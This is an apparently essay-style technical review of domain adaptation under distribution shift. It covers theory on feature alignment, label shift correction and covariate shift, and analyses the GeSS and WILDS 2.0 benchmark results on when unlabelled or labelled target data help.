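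Alignment methods such as DANN and CORAL are designed to make the first two terms small by training a featuriser so that source and target have similar feature distributions. This is safe if $\lambda^*$ does not increase, but it can increase because the classifier now uses the features instead of the raw inputs, and the featuriser may have discarded information needed for accurate classification.

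Zhao and colleagues constructed an example in which this goes as badly as possible. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, and the correct label is 1 above −½ and 0 below it. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, and the correct label is 1 below 3/2 and 0 above it. A classifier that outputs 1 between −½ and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either set of inputs, so $\lambda^*=0$.

Suppose the featuriser now adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no test could distinguish them. But the source label is 1 in the upper half of that range, while the target label is 1 in the lower half. Any prediction that is right for the source is therefore wrong for the target, so every classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, and a classifier with no errors on the source gets every target input wrong.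 The bound still holds, because $\lambda^*$ has risen from 0 to 1.

A featuriser that added 1 to each source input as before, but replaced each target input $x$ with $2-x$, would have worked. The features would match just as well, and the labels would match too. The developer cannot use source labels and target inputs to choose between the two featurisers, and so cannot tell which of the two worlds is the real one. In practice, the network's architecture and starting weights influence which alignment training finds, but they may not favour the right one.

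Different class proportions cause a further problem, even for a developer who is lucky with the alignment. Suppose half the source patches are tumour and 80% of the target patches are. If the features match perfectly, a classifier predicts tumour equally often in both places, say for a share $q$ of patches. Its source error is at least $|q-0.5|$ and its target error at least $|q-0.8|$, so the two add up to at least 30 points. (Matching only the means, as in the toy problem, leaves the distributions with different shapes, and the errors there added up to 19 points.)

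Zhao's group proved a general lower bound of this kind. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) concludes from it that methods which align features while minimising source error are "fundamentally flawed" when label proportions differ. This is fair when alignment is perfect and the proportions differ greatly. If the proportions differ by two points, the lower bound is only two points, and alignment could easily reduce error by more than that by removing the effect of a scanner.

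### Correcting for class proportions

If only the class proportions have changed, target inputs are enough to find the new proportions. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays from patients, 0.1% of whom have the disease. In January, it suddenly predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The clinic wants to know the real rate but has no new diagnoses to check against.

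Their solution works like the flu clinic's fever calculation, with the classifier's prediction in place of the fever. Suppose that, on held-out source data, a classifier flags 90% of positive patients and 20% of negative ones. Under label shift, these rates still apply at the target. If the classifier flags 62% of target patients, the share $p$ who are really positive satisfies

$$0.9p+0.2(1-p)=0.62,$$

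so $p=0.6$. The raw count of 62% is close to the truth here only by chance. If 10% of patients were positive, the same classifier would flag 27%.

With more classes, the equation becomes a system. Let $C_{ij}$ be the probability, on the source, that the classifier predicts class $i$ and the correct class is $j$, and let $\mu_i$ be the share of target inputs that it assigns to class $i$. The weights for the source examples are then $w=C^{-1}\mu$. If 10% of the source patients in the example were positive, the system is

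$$\begin{pmatrix}0.09&0.18\\0.01&0.72\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}w_+\\w_-\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.62\\0.38\end{pmatrix},$$

which gives $w_+=6$ and $w_-\approx0.44$. The developer retrains with each positive source patient counting six times and each negative one counting a little under half.

The classifier must respond differently to the different classes, or $C$ has no inverse, but it doesn't have to be accurate or well calibrated. Every class at the target must also appear in the source data. A poor classifier makes the estimate noisy. With 1,000 target patients, the flagged share of 62% has a standard error of 1.5 points, and dividing by the difference between the two rates (0.9 − 0.2) gives a standard error of 2.2 points for $p$. If the classifier flagged 55% of positives and 45% of negatives, the standard error for $p$ would be about 16 points. The error bound that Lipton and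 colleagues proved likewise shrinks as the source and target samples grow, and gets larger as the classifier gets worse at separating the classes.

*A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares this method with an older one based on maximum likelihood. The older method treats the classifier's predicted probabilities as the true ones and looks for the class proportions that best explain the target inputs. Because it uses the confidence of each prediction, it depends on that confidence being justified.

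The correction can be badly wrong if the inputs within each class have changed. In the balanced toy problem, the source model labels 92% of target patches as tumour because the scanner has darkened all the patches. Correcting this figure with the source model's error rates gives an estimate of 94% tumour, but the true share is 50%.

In this case the developer could have noticed that the label shift assumption was wrong. Under label shift, target readings have to be a mixture of the two source classes, centred on −1 and 1, and no such mixture has a cluster at 2.5. Unlabelled inputs can therefore be used to refute an assumption about the shift but not to confirm one, since the ordinary and reversed worlds both fit the readings perfectly.

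### Causes and effects

Label shift is a reasonable assumption for diagnosis because diseases cause symptoms. An epidemic changes how many people are ill without changing the symptoms the illness causes. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) turns this into a general argument about when unlabelled inputs can help.

They assume that the process which turns a cause into its effect carries no information about how common each cause is. Suppose the input causes the label, as when a model predicts from the temperature whether a park will be crowded. A developer can learn from a summer's worth of temperature readings which temperatures are common, but not how people respond to them. Knowing $P(X)$ better doesn't help estimate $P(Y\mid X)$, so on this argument extra unlabelled inputs are useless for learning the rule.

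In many tasks the label causes the input. For example, someone decides to write a 7 and produces an image of it, and the model has to infer the digit from the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture of one distribution per digit, so its clusters and gaps are evidence about where the boundaries between digits should go. Self-training and entropy minimisation rely on this structure.

Schölkopf's group checked this against results from three earlier studies but didn't prove a theorem about it. One study had compared a regression method with and without unlabelled data on 31 data sets. Schölkopf's group judged that the label caused at least some of the inputs in seven of them, and unlabelled data reduced the error in all seven ($p=0.0156$, the lowest possible value for a two-sided test of this kind with seven data sets). They judged that the inputs caused the label in nine others,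 where unlabelled data usually brought little improvement ($p=0.65$).

These numbers are small, and sorting into causes and effects required judgement. The unlabelled inputs also came from the same distribution as the labelled ones, so the comparison is evidence that inputs can carry information about labels, but only indirect evidence about adaptation to a shift. Adapting to a shift from unlabelled inputs also requires something about how labels produce inputs to stay fixed. For example, the colour of a slide is an effect of the tissue on it, but every input-only method still fails when the stain is reversed.

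### When source data are already enough

If the inputs cause the labels, it is natural to expect covariate shift, and the developer can learn the unchanged rule from labelled source data. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023) proved in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* that, in this setting, no method, even one that also uses target inputs, can beat ordinary training on source data alone by more than a constant factor.

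The result requires a well-specified model, which means that some setting of the model's parameters gives exactly the true $P(Y\mid X)$. Training by maximum likelihood chooses the parameters under which the source labels are most probable. With $n$ source examples, the excess loss on the target (the loss above that of the true parameters) is then at most of order

$$\frac{\operatorname{Tr}(\mathcal I_T\,\mathcal I_S^{-1})}{n},$$

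ignoring a logarithmic factor. $\mathcal I_S$ and $\mathcal I_T$ are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target, which measure how precisely an example from each would determine the parameters.

In a model with one parameter, $y=\beta x+\text{noise}$, the Fisher information is proportional to the average of $x^2$. If that average is 1 on the source and 4 on the target, the trace is 4, and 10,000 source labels are as informative as 2,500 target labels. Target inputs do not reduce this loss of information from the shift. Importance weighting would generally make the estimate worse, because it gives most of the influence to a minority of the examples.

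Unlabelled target inputs can help when the model can't represent the true function, because they show which part of the function it has to fit. Suppose $y=x^2$ and the developer fits a straight line. Source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and target inputs between 1 and 2. The best line for the source is $2x-\tfrac23$, which has a mean squared error of 0.089 on the target. Importance weighting drops the source examples below 1 and doubles the weight of the rest, which gives the line $3x-\tfrac{13}{6}$ and a target error of 0.0056, one-sixteenth as large. Ge and colleagues proved that weighted training is optimal in certain cases of this sort, provided the weights are bounded.

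They suggest that modern models are large enough to be approximately well specified. But a model flexible enough to contain the true rule usually contains many other rules that fit the source data equally well. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the training loss has a single minimum and that source data determine every parameter. If some feature never varies in the source, $\mathcal I_S$ has no inverse and the guarantee no longer holds.

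### How many source labels a target label replaces

Without a parametric model, a classifier has to learn the rule region by region, so it matters a great deal whether source examples fall where target inputs do. Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this with a number called the transfer exponent, $\gamma$. Take a ball of radius $r$ around a target input, with $r$ as a fraction of the width of the whole input space. The exponent is the smallest $\gamma$ for which some positive constant $c$ satisfies

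$$P_S(\text{ball})\ge c\,r^{\gamma}\,P_T(\text{ball})$$

for practically every target input and every radius. If $\gamma=0$, source examples are reasonably common everywhere the target has inputs. If $\gamma=4$, halving the radius can make source examples sixteen times scarcer relative to target examples. If some target inputs lie in a region with no source examples at all, $\gamma$ is infinite.

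With $n_S$ source labels and $n_T$ target labels, the best achievable excess error in the worst case is proportional to

$$\left(n_S^{\,d_0/(d_0+\gamma/\alpha)}+n_T\right)^{-(\beta+1)/d_0},\qquad d_0=2+\frac d\alpha.$$

Here $d$ is the dimension of the target inputs, $\alpha$ describes how smoothly the probability of a label varies with the input, and $\beta$ is larger when fewer inputs have a label probability close to 50%. This version assumes that target inputs are spread fairly evenly. Without that assumption, $d_0$ is larger by $\beta$. The expression in brackets is effectively the number of target labels, with source labels converted at a rate that depends on $\gamma$.

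Let $d=2$ and $\alpha=\beta=1$, so that $d_0=4$, and suppose the developer has 10,000 source labels. If $\gamma=0$, they count as 10,000 target labels. If $\gamma=4$, the exponent is $4/(4+4)=\tfrac12$, so they count as only 100. Adding 300 target labels then raises the total from 100 to 400 and halves the excess error. To get the same improvement from source labels alone, the developer would need 160,000 in total. These figures ignore constants, so only their proportions are useful.

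The formula has no term for unlabelled data. Kpotufe and Martinet proved that no method can beat this rate, even with exact knowledge of both input distributions, which is all that unlimited unlabelled data could provide. This agrees with the causal argument, because $P(X)$ carries no information about the rule here.

Developers can still use unlabelled inputs to decide which labels to request. Kpotufe and Martinet extend a procedure in which the developer looks at each target input's nearest neighbours and requests its label only if too few of those neighbours are source examples or inputs already chosen for labelling. They prove that this reaches nearly the best possible rate even if the developer doesn't know $\gamma$. When source examples cover the target well enough, the developer is likely to request no labels.

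### A break-even rule

All of these results on target labels assume that the same rule holds in the source and the target. If the rule has changed, source labels are biased, and collecting more of them won't remove the bias. The developer then has to decide when a few target labels are reliable enough to correct it.

Suppose a model predicts monthly rents accurately in one city, and otherwise identical flats in a second city cost $b=50$ euros more. Rents in the second city vary around their expected value with a standard deviation of $s=200$ euros. Descriptions of flats there don't reveal the difference if they omit the rents. With $n$ known rents from the second city, the model's developer can average the residuals (actual rent minus predicted rent) and add that average to every prediction for the city.

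Leaving out the variation that nobody could predict, the uncorrected model has a squared error of $b^2=2{,}500$. The correction removes the bias but adds the sampling error of the average, which has a variance of $s^2/n$. So the correction helps on average when

$$\frac{s^2}{n}<b^2,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad n>\frac{s^2}{b^2}=16.$$

With 4 rents, the corrected model has a squared error of 10,000, four times the uncorrected model's. With 64 rents, the error falls to 625.

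At the break-even point, the bias equals one standard error of the average residual. A conventional significance test requires about two standard errors, which would take 64 rents. Between 16 and 64 rents, the correction helps on average, even though there are too few labels to show reliably that the model is biased. A developer who roughly knows the size of $b$ can also apply part of the correction. The best fraction is $b^2/(b^2+s^2/n)$. With 4 rents, this is one-fifth, which reduces the squared error to 2,000, slightly better than leaving the model alone.

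Most corrections require estimating more than one number. With $r$ separate quantities, the sampling error is roughly $rs^2/n$, and the break-even point rises to $rs^2/b^2$, where $b^2$ is now the average squared error that a perfect correction would remove. Re-estimating a hundred coefficients takes about a hundred times as many labels as estimating one offset of the same overall size. Knowing in advance which few quantities have changed can therefore greatly reduce the number of labels needed.

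### Fine-tuning from several adapted starts

Ha and Chen worked out when source data and target inputs can provide that knowledge in linear models where the label causes the inputs. With $d$ input variables and $n$ target labels, any method that uses only target data has a worst-case excess error of at least order $d/n$, until the error levels off. If the shift affects only $r$ directions, their methods reduce this to about $r/n$, given enough source data and, for methods that use them, enough unlabelled inputs.

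The role of target inputs is clearest when a hidden factor, such as a change of scanner, adds variation to many measurements at once. One method for this case first finds the $r$ affected directions by comparing the covariance matrices of the source and target inputs. It then fits a model to the source labels using only combinations of measurements that the change does not affect. Finally, it uses the target labels to estimate how much correction the model needs along the $r$ affected directions.

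The method starts differently for other shifts. If the relationships among a few measurements have changed, it starts from the ordinary source model, lets only a few coefficients change, and doesn't need unlabelled target inputs. If the label now affects the measurements differently, the method compares several source domains to find combinations that are stable across all of them. It can also work without target inputs in this case, but it then has to estimate one extra direction.

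Since developers rarely know which kind of shift they have, Ha and Chen suggest fine-tuning from every plausible starting point and choosing the model that performs best on held-out target labels. The number of held-out labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate models. The guarantee holds if at least one candidate matches the real shift.

They tested this in simulations with 100 inputs. With a hidden factor affecting five directions, 100 target labels for training and another 100 for tuning and selection, the average excess squared errors were as follows:

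| Training | Excess error |
|---|---|
| One source domain | 53.6 |
| Alignment with target inputs | 24.9 |
| Fine-tuning from the source model | 1.14 |
| Fine-tuning from the aligned model | 0.28 |
| Choosing among several fine-tuned models | 0.43 |
| 2,000 target labels alone | 0.17 |

Aligning the source model using only target inputs removed about 54% of its excess error. Fine-tuning the source model on target labels removed 98%, and fine-tuning the aligned model instead removed three-quarters of what was left. A model trained on the 100 target labels alone had an error above 1,000, but this comparison makes the other methods look better than they should, because ordinary least squares is most unstable when the number of labels equals the number of coefficients. A standard penalty on large coefficients would probably have reduced that error enormously.

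The results on real measurements were closer. When models predicted the moisture of corn from near-infrared spectra taken with a different spectrometer, choosing among fine-tuned models gave a mean squared error of 0.020, compared with 0.036 for a model trained only on the 24 target labels. On spectra from a new variety of mango, the errors were 0.642 and 0.652. In the mango task, the selection method also used 120 held-out labels, twice the 60 in the training set, and the target-only model did not train on them.

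### Deep networks

The two-worlds argument makes no assumptions about the learner, so it applies to deep networks too. It does not show how often real shifts resemble the reversed stain, which only experiments can determine.

The positive guarantees are harder to carry over to deep networks. Ha and Chen need linear relationships for their methods and describe the extension to non-linear ones as an open problem. A deep network also learns its features during training, so $\lambda^*$ changes along the way. Two networks with the same source error and equally well-aligned features can have very different values of $\lambda^*$. Many networks are also pre-trained on large collections that are neither source nor target data, and none of these theorems include that additional information.

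The negative results concern worst cases, which can be far harder than real data. Suppose photographs vary along only 100 dimensions, and set $\alpha=\beta=1$ again. Kpotufe and Martinet's rate implies that halving the excess error takes $2^{51}$ (about two quadrillion) times as many target labels. Image classifiers improve much faster, so photographs must have structure that the worst case lacks. Unlabelled inputs may help a network learn that structure, even though they can't improve the worst-case rate.

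Ge and colleagues proved that source-only training is optimal up to a constant factor, under assumptions that few networks meet. Even where those assumptions hold, a method that used target inputs to halve the excess loss might be consistent with the theorem, and most developers would want such a method.

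## Controlled comparison: three levels of access on the same scientific data

In theory, how much target inputs and target labels help depends on what has changed between source and target. Testing this requires varying both the level of access to target data and the type of shift while holding the source data and the network fixed. Zou and colleagues built the GeSS benchmark to do this. They first posted it in 2023 and presented a revised version at NeurIPS in 2024.

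### Collisions, crystals and drug molecules

Every input in the benchmark is a set of points in three-dimensional space, such as the atoms of a molecule. The networks connect each point to its nearest neighbours and repeatedly combine information across those connections. Zou and colleagues used the EGNN, DGCNN and Point Transformer architectures. The results below are for EGNN unless another is named.

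The physics data are simulated particle collisions, and each point is a mark a particle left in the detector. The model must predict whether a collision contains a particular type of decay, the signal, among many background particles. A magnetic field bends the particles' tracks. In the source data, signal tracks are much straighter than background tracks, which makes them easy to spot.

Three of the ten shifts replace the source signals with decays whose tracks bend more. The average track radius is about 58,000 for one of the source decays, but 16,000, 8,800 and 4,000 for the three target decays, z′20, z′10 and τ. Background tracks average about 2,700, so a τ signal looks a lot like background. Two other shifts, PU50 and PU90, keep the source signal but add background, which raises the average number of tracks per collision from 56 in the source data to 233 and 408, respectively.

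The materials data cover more than 20,000 metal-organic frameworks, which are porous crystals of metal atoms joined by organic molecules. The model predicts each crystal's band gap, the energy an electron needs to move freely through it. The labels come from four calculation methods, which give different band gaps for the same crystal. Those that need little computation tend to underestimate the band gap, and the accurate ones need so much that their labels are scarce. The target labels come from HSE06 in one shift and HSE06* in another. In both cases the other three methods supply the source labels.

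In the drug data, the model predicts whether a molecule binds strongly to a protein. The target data differ from the source data in molecule size, scaffold (core structure), or assay (the laboratory procedure that measured the binding). Zou and colleagues class the size and scaffold shifts as covariate shift, the assay and band-gap shifts as concept shift, and the five physics shifts as conditional shift.

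### Eleven methods, one source training set

The labelled source training set is the same at every level of access. Six methods use no target data. One is ordinary source-only training, and the other five try to generalise better from the source alone. DANN and Deep CORAL also train on target inputs. The remaining three methods fine-tune all the parameters of a source-trained model and differ only in whether they use 100, 500 or 1,000 labelled target examples. Zou and colleagues ran each method three times. The band-gap tasks have eight methods instead of eleven because three of the methods that use no target data don't suit numerical predictions.

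These are the target results for EGNN. The physics figures are accuracies in percent. The drug figures are AUC in percent, the chance that the model ranks a random strong binder above a random weak one, so random guessing gives 50. The band-gap figures are mean absolute errors in electronvolts, so lower is better.

| Shift | Source only | CORAL | DANN | 100 labels | 500 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
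| Signal, z′20 | 89.1 | 89.1 | 89.5 | 78.3 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Signal, z′10 | 70.7 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 74.2 | 75.8 | 77.0 |
| Signal, τ | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.1 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| Background, PU50 | 87.7 | 87.0 | 87.2 | 84.2 | 87.1 | 87.6 |
| Background, PU90 | 81.0 | 79.0 | 80.7 | 77.9 | 82.1 | 83.4 |
| Molecule size | 65.0 | 64.8 | 65.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.4 |
| Scaffold | 68.2 | 68.6 | 67.7 | 67.2 | 68.9 | 70.7 |
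| Assay | 70.9 | 71.3 | 71.8 | 68.8 | 70.8 | 71.4 |
| Band gap, HSE06 | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.16 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.63 |
| Band gap, HSE06* | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

No level of access wins everywhere, and 100 labels made the model worse on eight of the ten shifts.

### A changed signal

Target inputs were most useful in the z′10 case. DANN raised accuracy from 70.7% to 77.4% without target labels, and fine-tuning on 1,000 labels reached 77.0%. The standard deviations across runs were 0.8 and 0.4 points, so the two results are effectively tied. DANN also beat source-only training by 6.4 points with DGCNN and 3.8 with Point Transformer, the other two architectures.

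Zou and colleagues explain this by dividing each input into a causal part, here the signal tracks, and an independent part, the background. The z′10 shift changes the causal part. Training on target inputs exposes the featuriser to the new signal tracks, which alignment can then match to the old ones. In both the source and the target, about 44% of collisions contain a signal, which also helps alignment.

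But CORAL had the same access and gained only 0.9 points. It gained 0.5 with Point Transformer and nothing with DGCNN. The unlabelled collisions contained useful information about the shift, but matching covariances was too crude to extract it. Testing only CORAL would have made unlabelled inputs look nearly useless here.

The tie with 1,000 labels is less certain than DANN's gain. In the first version of the paper, the fine-tuned EGNN model scored 72.8% with 1,000 labels and 68.7% with 100, which is below the source-only baseline. The revised main results give 77.0% and 74.2%, but the revised appendix still lists a validation accuracy of 72.8% for the 1,000-label model. Validation and test accuracies elsewhere in the signal tasks are usually within two points of each other, so one of these tables may be out of date. In the revised results, DGCNN with 1,000 labels scores three points below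 the source-only baseline and more than nine below DANN.

DANN's gains on the target came with losses on the source. In the τ case, target accuracy rose from 66.0% to 68.1%, while accuracy on held-out source collisions fell from 97.2% to 81.4%, so the sum of the two error rates rose from 37 points to 51. A plausible reason is that curvature separates the source signals from the background, and τ tracks curve almost as much as background tracks do. A featuriser can make source and target collisions look alike by discarding some of the information about curvature, but it then loses its best evidence on the source. Source accuracy fell by about seven points in the z′10 case and by less than two in the z′20 case, where the new tracks are straightest.

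A laboratory that only cares about the new decay can ignore this loss, and one that still needs the old decays can keep both models if it knows when to use each. Zou and colleagues did not measure the fine-tuned models' accuracy on source data, so we can't tell whether fine-tuning would have caused a smaller loss.

### A changed calculation

In the HSE06 case, the source-only model's mean absolute error was 1.10 electronvolts. DANN's was 1.16, but the difference was smaller than the source-only model's variation between runs. With the other two architectures, DANN did very slightly better than the source-only model. Fine-tuning on 100 labels reduced the error to 0.73, and 1,000 labels reduced it to 0.63. The first 100 labels provided more than three-quarters of the improvement that 1,000 did.

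This is almost exactly what the theory predicts. Zou and colleagues treat the distribution of crystals as unchanged, since only the method of calculation differs. On that assumption, an alignment method has no difference in inputs to correct, however many unlabelled crystals it receives. The average band gap is 3.86 electronvolts under HSE06 and 2.09, 2.68 and 2.95 under the three source methods. If those three contribute equally, the source average is 2.57 and the typical prediction is about 1.3 electronvolts too low. An average offset that large is easy to estimate from a few labels, although fine-tuning can correct more than the average.

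The HSE06* case involves the same crystals and the same kind of shift, but training with 100 labels made the model worse, with an error of 0.63 compared with 0.56 for source-only training. With 500 labels the error matched source-only training, and with 1,000 it was only 0.01 lower. The average band gap is 2.95 under HSE06* and about 2.88 in the corresponding source data, so there was little overall bias for the labels to remove. By the break-even rule, correcting a small bias reduces the error overall only when there are many labels.

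The source-only model did better on this target than on held-out source data, where its error was 0.62. The source labels mix three methods that disagree with one another, and a model that isn't told which method produced a label can't match all three. HSE06* lies between the extremes. Both band-gap tasks involve concept shift, but a developer deciding whether to pay for 100 labels needs to know the size of the change at least as much as its type.

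The assay results are another reason not to rely on the category of shift. They also involve concept shift, yet 1,000 labels raised the AUC only from 70.9 to 71.4. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is because the proportion of strong binders barely changes between source and target, and add that the molecules themselves may also differ. Another possibility is that there are too many different biases for 1,000 labels to correct, since the source data come from 307 assays and the target may be similarly mixed.

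### More background noise

Neither kind of target data helped in the PU50 case. Source-only training scored 87.7%, DANN 87.2%, and fine-tuning on 100 labels 84.2%. Fine-tuning on 1,000 labels only brought accuracy back to the source-only level. The best EGNN result came from MixUp, which trains on blends of pairs of source examples and uses no target data.

Fine-tuning on 100 labels hurts performance because the source-only model is already fairly accurate and fine-tuning lets every parameter change to fit a tiny sample. Zou and colleagues attribute the damage to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a network learned earlier, and suggest methods that restrict changes to the parameters. Later experiments on fine-tuning that preserves features test this idea directly. In the harsher PU90 case, where the source-only model has more room to improve, 500 labels were enough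 for a small improvement and 1,000 added 2.4 points.

The same pattern is stronger in the signal tasks. On the z′20 decay, the mildest signal shift, fine-tuning on 100 labels lowered the score by almost 11 points. A developer who noticed the drop could have kept the source model. These losses show that a procedure can waste labels, but they aren't evidence that the labels contain less information than unlabelled inputs.

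It's harder to explain why DANN failed on the background shifts. Extra background is rather like a new scanner at a hospital: it has no bearing on the label, so alignment ought to remove its effect. Zou and colleagues offer two explanations. The background shifts change the independent part of the input, not the signal, so the target inputs provide less guidance about the signal. They also change the number of tracks, whereas the signal shifts change the tracks' shape. Every background shift in the benchmark differs from every signal shift in both respects, so these experiments can't separate the two explanations. A shift that changed the curvature of the background tracks would help separate them.

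Another possibility is that four times as many tracks obscure some of the signals so much that no amount of adaptation could recover them. A model trained on thousands of labelled PU50 collisions would show how much accuracy is achievable, but the benchmark does not include one.

### Drug molecules

The drug tasks had the largest unexplained losses. In the size task, the source-only model's AUC fell from 91.1 on source molecules to 65.0 on the target, and the best result at any level of access was 65.5. In the scaffold task, AUC fell from 84.7 to 68.2, and 1,000 labels raised it to 70.7. CORAL gained half a point on scaffold and lost slightly on size, while DANN did the reverse. These differences are about as large as the standard deviations between runs.

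Alignment also had a disadvantage here that it didn't have in the physics tasks, because the label proportions differ between source and target. Strong binders make up 93% of the source training data and 79% of the target data in the size task, and 95% and 82% in the scaffold task. With proportions this different, a classifier must make errors if its source and target features match perfectly. AUC depends on ranking rather than a fixed boundary, so these errors may not lower it by an equal amount, but there is still little reason to expect much from DANN or CORAL here.

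The target data in these tasks isn't really one distribution either. In the size task, the source-only model's AUC was 79.0 on the target validation set and 65.0 on the target test set. Tuning on the validation set is therefore an unreliable guide to test performance. The fine-tuning labels came from both sets, so the size result is weak evidence about the effect of 1,000 labels from the test distribution alone.

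### Labels behind every level

Zou and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on labelled target validation data at every level, including the one that is supposed to have no target information. The validation sets contain 2,000 labelled examples for band gaps, at least 4,475 for the physics tasks and over 17,000 for the drug tasks. Each is larger than any set of target labels used for training.

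The comparison is less fair than it looks, because some methods benefit more than others from the shared validation data. DANN has settings that strongly affect the outcome, especially the alignment weight. The list of tuned settings includes none for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning benefited least from the target information in tuning, although it had the most target information in training. Careful choice of its learning rate or training length might well have avoided some of the damage from fine-tuning on 100 labels.

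The bias in DANN's favour could be large in the signal tasks. A developer without target labels would probably choose settings by accuracy on held-out source data. In the τ case, the DANN model that Zou and colleagues selected had a source validation accuracy of 82%, compared with 98% for source-only training. Choosing by source accuracy would almost certainly have selected a different model, probably one with weaker alignment. The z′10 model lost less source accuracy, but its selection has the same problem. Its 77.4% result shows that a useful alignment existed, but a developer with only unlabelled collisions might not have found it. Hidden use of target labels is a general problem in adaptation research, and re-evaluation studies have measured its effect.

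A developer who had 4,475 labelled collisions could also train on some of them. The benchmark doesn't include this approach, which would be the natural competitor to DANN as tested here.

### Inputs seen in advance

The input-only methods train on the inputs of the whole target data set (27,000 collisions in the signal tasks), including the test examples. This doesn't reveal any test labels, and it's realistic for a laboratory that has already collected everything it wants to classify. It's less realistic for a model that will keep receiving new data, because DANN would then have to classify collisions it had not aligned during training. With so many inputs from the same simulator, the advantage of training on the test inputs is probably small, but a held-out set would have measured it with almost no extra work.

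The amounts of data also differ. Comparing 27,000 unlabelled collisions with 100 labelled ones is useful in practice because many laboratories face a similar choice. But it can't show how much a label adds to an input, since the number of inputs changes too. Measuring that would require training on the same 1,000 target collisions with and without their labels.

Ha and Chen combined unlabelled and labelled target data in their linear simulations, but no method in the benchmark does. The z′10 case is an obvious place to try this with a deep network, because DANN and the labels each help there separately. The benchmark also has no model trained on the target labels alone and none trained on pooled source and target labels. Pooling would have been especially informative where fine-tuning did harm, because keeping the source examples in the training set could have limited forgetting.

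Without a fully labelled reference, nobody can calculate a recovered share for any of the ten shifts. A source-only EGNN model identifies 97% of source collisions correctly, but τ signals look so much like background that even a fully supervised model might do far worse on them. DANN's two-point gain on τ signals could therefore be a small part of the possible improvement or most of it.

Zou and colleagues draw each of their general lessons, such as using DANN when the shape of the signal changes and labels when the labelling rule changes, from a few examples, and they support the lessons with those same results. The z′10 and HSE06 results fit the theory well, and the HSE06 result is large and consistent across all three architectures. The rest of the scheme needs testing on shifts that Zou and colleagues did not use to devise it.

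### Later work on materials and molecules

*MOOD* (2026), which cites GeSS, studies a related problem: whether an already trained network can be used to detect unfamiliar materials. Such detection would be useful before deciding whether to collect labels. But it would probably miss the HSE06 shift, because the crystals are familiar and only the calculation has changed.

*Benchmarking GNNs for OOD Materials Property Prediction with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) evaluates how well graph networks estimate their own uncertainty on materials that differ from those in training. It builds on work by Omee and colleagues, who split materials by structure and found that accuracy fell significantly on the unfamiliar ones. Good uncertainty estimates could help a laboratory choose which crystals to label first. Like detection, though, they can miss consistent errors, since a model trained on quick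 calculations can be confident even when its predictions are consistently too low.

Segal and Netanyahu (2025), in *Known Unknowns*, try to predict property values higher than any in the training data, without labels from that range. Their method uses analogies between materials so that it can apply a known relation between inputs and values to a new pair. It identified three times as large a share of the materials with out-of-range values as methods that don't use analogies, and two and a half times as large a share of the molecules. HSE06 band gaps are also higher on average than the source labels, but this kind of extrapolation assumes that the rule linking a structure to its value still holds. When the same crystal has one band gap under PBE and another under HSE06, the developer needs labels from the new calculation or some prior knowledge of how the two differ.

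## Benchmarks of real-world shifts with a fully labelled reference

Zou and colleagues could not measure how much of the achievable improvement each of their methods delivered, because GeSS has no model trained on a fully labelled target. Sagawa and colleagues released the WILDS 2.0 benchmark in 2021 and trained such models for half of its data sets. The benchmark adds 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight existing data sets and leaves their labelled training and test sets unchanged.

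Developers meet these shifts in practice. Models have to recognise tumours at a new hospital, animals at new camera traps, and land use in satellite images taken after the training period. They also have to estimate the wealth of areas in new countries, find wheat heads in new fields, predict the activity of molecules with new scaffolds, and classify online comments and product reviews.

In more than 600 runs, Sagawa and colleagues compared source-only training with alignment, self-training and self-supervised methods. They tried ten random settings for each method on each data set and chose the best using labelled examples from a separate validation distribution, such as another hospital. Using these labels doesn't leak test labels, but a developer whose out-of-distribution data was all unlabelled wouldn't have them.

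### How much of the gap the methods closed

In four data sets, Sagawa and colleagues hid the labels of the "unlabelled" examples. To train the fully labelled reference, they restored these labels and added the examples to the source data. They did not train on the test examples. The table shows the input-only method with the best target score on each data set. Macro F1 averages a measure of precision and recall over all species, so rare species count as much as common ones.

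| Task and measure | Source only | Best input-only method | Fully labelled | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, accuracy in the worst region | 34.8 | 37.8 (Noisy Student) | 58.7 | 13% |
| Camera traps, macro F1 | 32.2 | 32.1 (Noisy Student) | 44.0 | −1% |
| Online comments, accuracy on the worst group | 66.6 | 66.9 (Pseudo-Label) | 69.4 | 11% |
| Product reviews, accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | 54.2 | 53.9 (masked language modelling) | 56.4 | −14% |

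The satellite images have the widest gap, and Noisy Student closed 3 of its 24 points. The standard deviations across runs were 1.5 points for the baseline and 0.6 for Noisy Student, so the gain is probably real, but the share of the gap closed could be several percentage points higher or lower. The hidden labels raised the score on held-out source images by only 4.8 points, so they helped mainly because they came from the target period, and much less because they added to the number of labels.

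On the camera traps, no input-only method beat the baseline, and some did much worse. CORAL's recovered share was −36% and SwAV's was −27%. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that the methods may have failed because they used images from extra cameras, whereas the original FixMatch experiments drew labelled and unlabelled images from the same distribution.

But the reference model also trained on images from those extra cameras, and it gained 11.8 points. The images were clearly relevant to the test cameras, but the input-only methods couldn't exploit them without labels. About 13% of the images show species that appear in neither the labelled training set nor the test set, so any pseudo-label for them is bound to be wrong. Sagawa and colleagues left these images out when they trained the reference, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the input-only methods.

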